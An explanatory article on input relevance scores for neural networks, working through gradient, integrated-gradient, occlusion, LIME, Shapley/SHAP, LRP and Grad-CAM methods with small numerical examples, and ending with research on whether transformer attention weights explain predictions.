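# Input relevance scores: what a person can and cannot read from them about a model

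## What is an input relevance score?

An input relevance score is a number that measures how much one part of a model's input counted towards one particular output. The part can be a word in a film review, a patch of a photograph or a column in a table of patients. Researchers compute these scores because neural networks with many layers do far more arithmetic than anyone can follow. The scores condense that arithmetic into one number per part, and software displays the numbers as colours that a person can take in at a glance. Checking whether the coloured picture is right about the model is harder than producing it.

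Relevance scores are also called attribution, contribution, importance or saliency scores. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses "relevance" for each pixel's share of an image classifier's output.

### Many inputs, one number

For scoring, a model is a function that takes a list of inputs and returns one number. An input node is any unit of the input that receives its own score. Most networks return many numbers at once (an image classifier returns one for each class), so the user must first pick which quantity to explain, called the target score. The relevance scores depend on this choice. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran Google's Inception network on a photograph of an acoustic guitar. Its top three classes were electric guitar (probability 0.32),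 acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21), and each class produced a different map of the same photograph. The map for electric guitar, the wrong answer, highlighted the fretboard.

An attribution method takes the model, the input and the target score and returns one relevance score per input node. A positive score marks evidence for the target, a negative score marks evidence against it, and a score near zero marks an input that made little difference.

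Someone who blames a delay on the snow is comparing the day with a day without snow. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues that relevance scores need the same kind of comparison, using a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the information. The paper uses a black image as the baseline for photographs. For a table, the average value of each column is a common choice.

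People usually see the scores for an image as a heat map laid over the picture, not as raw numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues made one for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. They showed positive scores in green and negative scores in red. The lesions had green rims and red interiors, so the researchers concluded that the network relied on the lesions' edges.

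For text, software shades the words by their scores. The same researchers did this for a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. The words "how many" counted strongly towards "number", as expected. In a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the word "charles" counted towards "yes or no", although the name doesn't signal a yes-or-no question in English.

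Scores for a table usually appear as a bar chart with one bar per column. The bars point one way for evidence in favour of the prediction and the other way for evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues open with an imaginary patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. Sneezing and headache count in favour of the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

### A case where nothing is in doubt

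Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example that needs no computer. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

Suppose the person puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The baseline is zero, meaning no investment. Each investment's relevance score is then its weight times the amount invested.

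| Input node | Value | Weight | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment x₁ | 100,000 | 1.05 | 105,000 |
| Investment x₂ | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Sum, equal to C | | | 115,000 |

(The paper misprints the second product as 1,000.) The scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Completeness alone does not make scores right. Bach and colleagues show this with a formula that divides a linear model's output in proportion to the absolute size of each term. If the two terms are +3 and −1, the output is 2 and the formula gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5. These add up to 2, but the second input appears as evidence in favour even though it lowered the output.

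In a linear model, the products predict the effect of every removal. Removing the first investment lowers C by 105,000, and removing the second lowers it by 10,000, whatever the size of the first. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five attribution methods they compared all return these products when the model is linear, and that when a model does not behave linearly, none of the five can predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs.

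Even in this example, the right numbers to use depend on the exact question. A person deciding where to invest one more dollar should compare the weights, and the second investment's weight is almost ten times the first's. To find out where the $115,000 came from, they should look at the products, because the first investment's product is more than nine tenths of the total. The scores also depend on the baseline. If the person already held $90,000 in the first investment and wants to know what the latest deposits added, the baseline becomes 90,000 and 0, and the scores are nearly equal at 10,500 and 10,000.

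### Why a deep network is different

The weights of a linear model are the same for every input, so a reader only has to learn them once. In an image network, a pixel's contribution changes from picture to picture, as *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) points out, so many methods score one input at a time.

Slopes, the natural substitute for weights, can also mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a standard building block of networks that returns its argument if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so slope times value gives x a score of zero, even though x is the only input and moving it from the baseline of 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

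A deeper problem is that inputs act together. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of its two inputs. If x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and the baseline is zero for both, the output is 1. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, assigns all of it to x₁, because x₁ sets the value. A rule from the economics of cost sharing assigns half to each input. A third method removes one input at a time and scores it by how much the output drops. Removing either input takes the output to zero, so each scores 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the first two answers "somewhat subjective".

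The problem in this example arises without anyone making a mistake. As Ancona and colleagues explain, a network can learn interactions among any number of inputs, and one number per input cannot fully record them. The size of the problem depends on the model. When Ancona and colleagues scored the words of film reviews for a very shallow network, all the methods agreed, because the network behaved almost linearly and each word counted nearly the same regardless of the words around it. For networks in general, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report those assumptions along with the heat map.

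### Why score the inputs at all?

Relevance scores could instead be given to a network's internal parts, but scores on inputs are easier to interpret because people already know what the inputs are. They can recognize the word "headache" or the part of a photograph that shows a guitar. An internal unit is a position in a long list of numbers, so a person can't interpret a high score on it until someone has found out what the unit responds to and named it.

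People can read relevance scores when the scores are for units they recognise without labels. But text classifiers often work on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, and image classifiers often work on three colour values per pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore scored whole words and patches of similar neighbouring pixels, whatever inputs the classifier used. They also limited the scored words to six per document in one experiment with people and ten in another, because no one can make sense of hundreds of weighted features.

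Scores for readable units, such as patches of an image, cannot explain every prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The sepia tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of any set of patches cannot explain the label. Input scores also leave out everything that happens between input and output. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, distinguishes which inputs a model used from how it processed them, and assigns the second question to other techniques that study the network's components.

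### What "the model attended to" can mean

People often sum up a heat map by saying that it shows what the model attended to. The phrase runs together three different things.

An attention weight is a quantity inside the model that looks like a relevance score. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, contain attention heads, which mix information from several positions in the text. An attention weight is the share that one position receives in that mixture. It is easy to extract, but information also reaches the output by other routes. Sundararajan and colleagues made this point about an older type of network, in which an input word could also influence an output word through a memory cell and a recurrent state.

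Another is dependence, which is whether the output would have been different if this input had been different. Relevance scores are supposed to measure this, and a user can check it by experiment. If the word "France" scores high when a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", Bau Lab advises changing "France" to "Italy" and seeing whether the answer changes to "Rome".

The last is attention in people. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes it as the flexible control of limited computational resources. Eye movements reveal some of it, because the eye sees sharply only at the centre of gaze, but people can also attend to the edge of their visual field without moving their eyes. Lindsay writes that the relation between research on human attention and the attention mechanisms of artificial networks is "not always clear".

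*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016) compared models' attention maps with maps of the image regions that people chose to look at to answer a question about a picture. The most accurate model's maps had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the human maps. Generic maps of eye-catching regions, made without regard to the question, reached 0.49, but mostly because people tend to look at the centre of a picture. After a correction for this, the generic maps did poorly and the model's result held up. These correlations don't show what a model's answer depends on, because its attention map can match the human maps while its answer depends on something else.

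### Readable, plausible, faithful

An explanation is plausible when it convinces a person, whether or not it is true of the model. It is faithful when it correctly reports what the model's output depended on. Definitions of faithfulness vary in wording, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that most authors define it only informally, but the contrast with plausibility stays the same. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that the two must be kept apart and uses an invented system to show why.

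Their imaginary system shades random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the shaded content words convincing and the shaded punctuation odd, so they accept the right answers, reject the wrong ones and do better at their task. The display is always readable, and it is plausible when the answer is correct, but the scores are random and don't show how the model reached any answer.

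A faithful map can also look silly because the model relies on something silly, and a person may well blame the map. Ancona and colleagues warn that people who compare attribution methods by eye will favour those that match their expectations over those that reflect the network more closely.

### What people want from the scores

Developers want input relevance scores so they can find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. The words highlighted as relevant in one post included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The test accuracy did not reveal this fault, but on separately gathered web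 pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time, not far above chance.

People affected by a decision want grounds to contest it, and the size of each score can matter to them as much as the ranking. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data, where completeness lets the scores account for the whole amount. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a higher-stakes case, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation were plausible but unfaithful, which they suggest may be the worst possible outcome there, the defence would be arguing against factors that didn't produce the prediction.

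Other users only want to know whether to rely on an output. A doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to predict "flu" can compare them with what she knows about the patient, and a retina specialist can use a heat map when a case falls between two grades. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a single prediction from trust in the model as a whole, which someone needs before using it on cases that nobody will check. Since each explanation covers only one prediction, they propose helping people judge the whole model by showing them a small set of explained predictions, which an algorithm selects to cover as many of the important features as possible.

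## How are the scores computed?

Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods for computing relevance scores, but most are variations on a few ideas. The methods differ in what they measure and in what access to the model they require. Some only require running the model on altered inputs, while others require its gradients or the values of its internal units.

A function of two inputs is enough to see this by hand:

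f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ · x₂ + x₁

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the output is 6 + 2 = 8. The 2 comes from x₁ alone, but the 6 depends on both inputs, and most of the differences between the methods come from how they treat it.

### Slopes at the input

The simplest score is the slope of the output with respect to each input, ∂f/∂xᵢ. Together these slopes form the gradient. In the example, the slope for x₁ is x₂ + 1 = 4 and the slope for x₂ is x₁ = 2, so the scores are (4, 2). Each score measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the other stays fixed. For instance, raising x₁ from 2 to 2.01 raises the output by 0.04.

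Software computes all the slopes in one backward pass, which works from the output back to the inputs, so scoring ten thousand pixels takes little more time than scoring ten. The user needs access to the model's internals, and the model must have useful slopes. A decision tree doesn't, because its output changes in jumps and its slope is zero almost everywhere.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version for photographs that scores each pixel by the largest absolute slope among its three colour values. Absolute values have no sign, so the scores cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

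A slope also depends on the unit of measurement. If x₂ is a length in metres, rewriting the model to take centimetres lowers the slope for x₂ from 2 to 0.02 without changing any prediction. Multiplying each slope by the value of its input removes this problem, because the value grows by the same factor as the slope shrinks. The result, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, is called "gradient times input".

In the example, the method gives scores of 8 and 6. Each score is the amount the output would fall if that input went to zero and the output's slope with respect to it stayed constant. The scores add up to 14, although the output is only 8, because the product, 6, is counted in full in both.

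### Slopes along a path

Integrated gradients avoids the double counting by averaging the slopes between a baseline x′ and the input x. It then multiplies each average by the distance that the input has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (2, 3) consists of the points (2α, 3α) for α from 0 to 1. Along this line, the slope for x₁ is 3α + 1, which averages 2.5, and the slope for x₂ is 2α, which averages 1. Multiplying these averages by the input values 2 and 3 gives scores of 5 and 3, which add up to 8. Each score includes half of the product, and the score for x₁ also includes the 2 from its own term.

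The scores are complete because adding up the slopes along any path gives the total change in the output. The scores measure how that change divides among the inputs when they all move from the baseline together at a steady pace.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over small steps, each of which needs one gradient computation. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough for most of their networks, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Too few steps can make a score inaccurate. For f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), Sarpong and Commey's example of a slope that fades, the output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but a single step taken at the input itself gives a score of 0.034. Twenty steps give 0.874 and 300 give 0.985. A user can catch such errors by comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output, and reduce them by adding steps until the two agree.

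A path other than the straight line can give different scores. Changing x₁ first and then x₂ gives (2, 6), while changing x₂ first gives (8, 0), because x₂ has no effect while x₁ is zero. The scores add up to 8 for any path. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role in the function and have equal values.

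### What the baseline changes

Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) changes the scores in the example to (3, 3). The output at the new baseline is 2, so the rise divided between the inputs is now 6 instead of 8. The product accounts for 5 of that rise, with 2 going to x₁ and 3 to x₂. The other term adds 1 to the score of x₁. x₁ had a clearly higher score with the old baseline, and now the two scores are equal, although the model and its prediction are the same.

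For a real model, someone has to choose the baseline, the input that stands for "nothing there". Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one for which the model's target output is near zero, so that the relevance scores account for almost the whole output. They also want the baseline to carry no signal, because an attacker can make tiny, carefully designed changes to a picture of a microscope that bring the model's output for "elephant" to zero. If that picture were the baseline, traces of the changes could show up in the heat map. A black image meets both conditions for photographs, and for text they suggest a vector of zeros for each word.

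With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black always scores zero, because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. This would be true even if a network recognised pandas entirely by their black patches. Sarpong and Commey consider the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred copy or an average image. One can also average the scores over many baselines drawn from the training data, which multiplies the computation by the number of baselines.

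### Removing parts of the input

Occlusion needs no slopes. The user replaces one part of the input, runs the model again and records the drop in the output:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

Occlusion gives scores of (8, 6) because setting x₁ to zero takes the output from 8 to 0, and setting x₂ to zero takes it from 8 to 2. These scores match gradient times input because f is a straight line in each input when the other is fixed. The two methods can differ on other functions. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, occlusion gives 1 and gradient times input gives 0.

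Each occlusion score correctly measures the effect of removing that one part. The scores don't show what happens when several parts are removed together, and here they count the product twice, just as gradient times input does. They can also miss a shared effect. Suppose a model returns the larger of two inputs and both inputs are 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both score zero, yet removing both takes the output to 0. The same could happen with a film review that contains both "awful" and "dreadful".

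Occlusion works on any model the user can run, but scoring every pixel of a 100 by 100 image would take 10,000 extra runs. Users therefore usually slide a larger patch across the image. The size of the patch and the colour that fills it both affect the map, and a filled patch can make the image unlike anything the model saw in training. A more careful version fills the patch with many values that are plausible given its surroundings and averages the results, but it needs a second model to supply those values.

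### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, removes several parts at a time. It makes many copies of the input with random words or image patches missing and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results. The linear model has the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ

where z′ᵢ is 1 if part i is present in the copy and 0 if it is missing. The fitted φᵢ are the relevance scores. The fit minimises the squared difference between f and g, giving each copy z a weight of exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. Before the final fit, LIME selects the few parts that will get scores.

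The worked example has four possible copies. The output is 8 with both inputs present, 2 with only x₁, 0 with only x₂ and 0 with neither. If all four copies have equal weight, the best linear fit has scores of (5, 3). If the weight halves with each missing input, the scores become (6, 4). If the empty copy has almost no weight, they approach (8, 6), the scores from occlusion. The definition of "nearby" can therefore change the scores a lot, even when the fit uses every possible copy.

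The fit can also be poor. With equal weights, the linear model predicts 6.5 for the complete input, but the true output is 8. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that software can measure this error on the sampled copies and show it to the user.

LIME uses only the model's outputs, but it needs thousands of them. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 copies, and about ten minutes to explain one from the Inception image network. Because the copies are random, a second run can return somewhat different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting the explanation.

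### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For relevance scores, the players are the input nodes. Let S be a set of inputs, d the total number of inputs and v(S) the output when only the inputs in S are present. The score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the amount that input i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The score is thus the average amount that the input adds when inputs arrive one at a time in random order.

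In the example with baseline (0, 0), if x₁ arrives first it adds 2 and x₂ then adds 6. If x₂ arrives first it adds nothing and x₁ then adds 8. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of 5 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. With baseline (1, 1), whichever input arrives first adds 2 and the other adds 4, so both scores are 3.

Integrated gradients gives the same scores here because f contains no squares or other powers. For x₁² · x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x₁ two thirds of the output and x₂ one third, while the Shapley value gives each a half. Shapley values depend only on what happens when each input is fully present or fully absent. Integrated gradients uses the slopes between the baseline and the input, where x₁² · x₂ changes faster with x₁ than with x₂. The cost-sharing rule that split min(x₁, x₂) evenly was the Shapley value.

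Computing the scores exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the inputs. With d inputs there are 2^d subsets, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. Software usually samples orderings of the inputs instead, but for an image of 10,000 pixels even one ordering takes 10,000 runs of the model.

### SHAP and the meaning of "absent"

Most models can't run with an input missing, so v(S) needs a definition. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) define it as the model's expected output given the values of the inputs in S. They call the resulting Shapley values SHAP values. Because this expectation is hard to compute, they suggest treating the inputs as independent. The software can then fill in the missing inputs with values from other examples, without checking that those values fit the inputs that are present.

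The shortcut of treating columns as independent can change the scores substantially. Suppose two columns of a table always hold the same number, with an average of zero, a model returns the first column, and the input is (1, 1). Under the original definition, knowing either column is enough to determine the output, so each scores 0.5. If the software treats the columns as independent, knowing the second doesn't help predict the output, so the scores are (1, 0).

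Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which definition to use. Some favour breaking the link between columns, because otherwise a column the model never uses can get a nonzero score. Others object that this runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data. A user who wants to know which columns the model uses should prefer (1, 0), while (0.5, 0.5) describes what each column reveals about the output.

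Lundberg and Lee also prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores plus a constant for the empty input must add up to the output. Second, a missing input must score zero. The third property, consistency, requires that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much to every set as before, that input's score must not fall. The proof determines the scores only after someone has chosen v, so it does not determine which of the two answers to use for the duplicated column.

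Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP finds the scores by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but with different weights. For a copy with |z′| of M parts present, the weight is

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|)]

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose |z′| parts out of M. The weight is infinite when all or none of the parts are present, which forces the fit to be exact there. In the worked example, the linear model must return 0 for the empty input and 8 for the full one, and the best fit under that constraint is (5, 3). With many inputs, Kernel SHAP samples the copies and gets an approximation. For models built from decision trees, a method called TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly by using the structure of the trees.

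### Passing relevance back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method of Bach and colleagues, uses the network's internal layers to compute the scores. It treats the output, f(x), as the total relevance and divides it among the units of the layer below. It then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the inputs. Under the conservation rule, the relevance in every layer must add up to f(x).

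Conservation alone leaves many possible divisions. The basic rule divides the relevance Rₖ of a unit k in proportion to what each lower unit contributed to it:

share of unit i = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the value of the lower unit and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to k. A unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the units above it.

Take a small network with two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output y = h₁ + h₂. At the input (2, 1), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and y is 4. The hidden units therefore receive relevances of 3 and 1. The inputs contributed 2 and 1 to h₁, and 2 and −1 to h₂, which gives these shares:

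| Input node | Share from h₁ | Share from h₂ | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| x₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The input x₂ feeds both hidden units but scores zero, because it raises h₁ by exactly as much as it lowers h₂. The zero is correct as long as x₁ is larger than the absolute value of x₂, since the output then equals 2x₁ and changing x₂ has no effect. But a zero here doesn't mean that the network never uses x₂. At (2, 3), h₂ is switched off, the output is 5 and x₂ scores 3.

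For the input (2, 1), gradient times input and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero also give (4, 0). Occlusion gives (3, 0) and the Shapley value gives (3.5, 0.5), because both require running the network at (0, 1), where x₂ alone produces an output of 1.

In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added inside the units), LRP's basic rule always reduces to gradient times input. The scores then add up to the output even though the network isn't linear, so Sarpong and Commey are too strict when they list gradient times input as complete only for linear models.

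The basic rule divides by zero when the contributions to a unit add up to zero. The ε-rule, a common fix, moves the denominator away from zero by a constant ε. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes its use on networks that classify images of tissue, with ε = 1 in the final classification layer and another rule in the layers below. Some of the relevance disappears under the ε-rule. With ε = 1 in both layers of the small network, the scores become 2.0 and 0.2, which add up to 2.2 instead of 4. The loss is smaller when the values inside the network are large compared with ε.

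LRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass. The user needs every weight and internal value in the network, and a rule for each kind of layer. A related method, DeepLIFT, passes back the differences between the network's internal values on the actual input and those on a reference input.

### Grad-CAM for images

Grad-CAM also uses the inside of a network, but its scores start from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. This layer holds a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern appears. As Wang and colleagues explain, Grad-CAM weights each map by the average slope of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

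map = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ)

where Aₖ is a feature map and wₖ its weight. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. One backward pass is enough, but the map is coarse, shows only evidence in favour of the class and doesn't divide the output among the pixels.

### Properties that can be proved

Nobody has a list of true scores for a deep network, so researchers also compare methods by properties that follow from the formulas, which they call axioms. Completeness is one axiom, and three more matter for judging the methods.

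Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in only one input node and the outputs differ, that node must have a non-zero score. If the function doesn't depend on an input at all, that input must score zero. Plain gradients fail the first part wherever the output has gone flat. So do deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two variants of the gradient that block negative signals on the way back. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with the network

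ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

When x₁ is above 1, raising x₂ from zero lowers the output, yet both variants always give x₂ a score of zero. The original SHAP definition fails the second part for the duplicated column, because it gives a score of 0.5 to a column the model never uses.

Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of several models that vote on an answer. Linearity also lets us check the worked example. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives (3, 3) for x₁ · x₂ and (2, 0) for x₁, which add up to (5, 3).

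Implementation invariance means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the network above with

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The second network subtracts 1 before the inner ReLU instead of after it, but the two networks always give the same final output. At (3, 1) both return 1. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, but the basic LRP rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. DeepLIFT also gives the two networks different scores. This pair shows that the basic LRP rule isn't invariant in general, though Sarpong and Commey describe LRP as invariant under its standard rules for certain architectures. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) agrees with Sundararajan and colleagues that LRP and DeepLIFT aren't invariant, and lists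 SHAP among the methods that are.

The argument for requiring invariance is that training can produce either version of a network by chance, and the difference doesn't matter to a user who only cares about the input and output. Someone studying a particular network's internal computation might want to see the difference.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per explanation | Scores for f at (2, 3) | Complete? |
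|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slopes | 1 backward pass | (4, 2) | No |
| Gradient times input | Slopes | 1 backward pass | (8, 6) | For some models |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes | Usually 20 to 300 passes | (5, 3) | Yes |
| Occlusion | Outputs only | 1 run per part | (8, 6) | No |
| LIME | Outputs only | Often thousands of runs | (5, 3) to (8, 6) | Not in general |
| Shapley value | Outputs only | 2^d runs if exact | (5, 3) | Yes |
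| LRP, basic rule | Weights and internal values | 1 backward pass | Depends on the network | Yes |

The scores in the table use a baseline of zero where the method needs one. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value from a fixed baseline both satisfy all four axioms but give different scores for x₁² · x₂, so the axioms don't determine a single method. Wang and colleagues add that axioms may not be enough to make an explanation meaningful or useful.

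### Five choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to five choices, which users often make unknowingly by accepting the software's default settings. Each choice changed the scores in at least one of the examples above.

| Choice | What it settles | Effect in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for an input to be absent | Duplicated column: (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5) |
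| Reference | What the input is compared with | Baseline (0, 0): (5, 3); baseline (1, 1): (3, 3) |
| Path | How the inputs move from the baseline | Straight line: (5, 3); x₁ first: (2, 6) |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered copies count, and how much | LIME with equal weights: (5, 3); halving weights: (6, 4) |
| Conservation rule | How a unit's relevance divides among the units below | Basic rule: (4, 0); ε = 1: (2.0, 0.2) |

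No method needs all five. Integrated gradients needs a reference and a path, while LRP needs a conservation rule.

To help researchers report these choices, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items. Three items describe the question:

- the model and the target score
- the input nodes, and any processing of the scores before display
- the baseline

Four describe the method:

- the value function or perturbation distribution
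- the path or sampling scheme
- the axioms that hold and those that fail
- the size of the approximation, with its random seeds and likely error

The last three concern the evidence:

- a check that the scores change when someone scrambles the model or its training data
- a measurement of faithfulness or stability
- the known ways in which the method can fail in this setting

Before displaying the scores as a map, software may take absolute values, smooth the map or cut off extreme scores, so two maps of identical scores can look quite different.

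A full report can be short. In one of Sarpong and Commey's examples, the target score is an image network's raw score for the predicted class, before conversion to a probability. The input nodes are pixels, and the baseline is a heavily blurred image. The method is integrated gradients along a straight line with 200 steps, and the error is below 1% relative to a 2,000-step run. The axioms and tests take a few more lines.

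The same information helps when two methods disagree, as they often do. Sarpong and Commey advise checking first that both methods explain the same target score and use the same input nodes, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring how much of the gap comes from approximation error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement. By that standard, (5, 3) and (3, 3) don't disagree, because they were computed for the same input with different baselines.

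## Do attention weights show what the model used?

An attention weight describes only one mixing step inside a transformer and does not show whether that step mattered for the output. The weights are easy to display because the transformer computes them whenever it runs. Software can shade the words by their weights without a separate attribution method, so nobody has to choose a baseline or a path.

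### What one head computes

Inside a transformer, a vector (a list of numbers) represents each position in the text. To update position i, a head first compares it with every position j:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The query qᵢ and the key kⱼ are vectors that the head computes from the two positions, and d is the number of entries in each. A function called softmax turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

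αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors vⱼ, which hold the information it takes from each position:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ

Position j contributes αᵢⱼvⱼ to this sum, so its contribution depends on the value vector as well as the weight. (Here vⱼ includes a final matrix multiplication that many descriptions write separately.) Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a display of the weights leaves out the vectors.

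Suppose a head is updating the position of "film" in the text "awful film.", which has three tokens:

| Token | s | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 1 | 0.24 | (3, 4) | (0.73, 0.98) | 1.22 |
| film | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 2) | (0.00, 0.18) | 0.18 |
| full stop | 2 | 0.67 | (0.03, 0.04) | (0.02, 0.03) | 0.03 |

A heat map of the weights would highlight the full stop, but nearly all of the output, (0.75, 1.19), comes from "awful".

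The full stop still has an effect, because its weight leaves less for the other tokens. Without it, the weights of "awful" and "film" would rise to 0.73 and 0.27, and the output vector would be almost three times as long. So the token can greatly change the head's output even though it contributes almost no information.

### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then combined these vectors.

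Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with the slopes of the output. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For the BiLSTM, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. For a simpler network that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the difference arises because a BiLSTM's vector for the word "waste" can also contain information from the rest of the review, so a weight on that vector isn't a weight on the word alone.

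Next they changed only the attention weights in the trained network. Shuffling the weights among the words often barely moved the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave nearly the same output. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the replacements highlighted "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in them strongly indicate the disease, and moving the weights away from those words did change the prediction.

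In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the output. They set weights to zero in trained text classifiers and rescaled the rest. Removing the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but the predicted class stayed the same in the vast majority of cases.

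Serrano and Smith removed attention weights in order, ranked either by attention or by slope, until the class changed. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, ranking by slope needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for more than half of the texts. In models without this mixing, attention generally did as well as slopes or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

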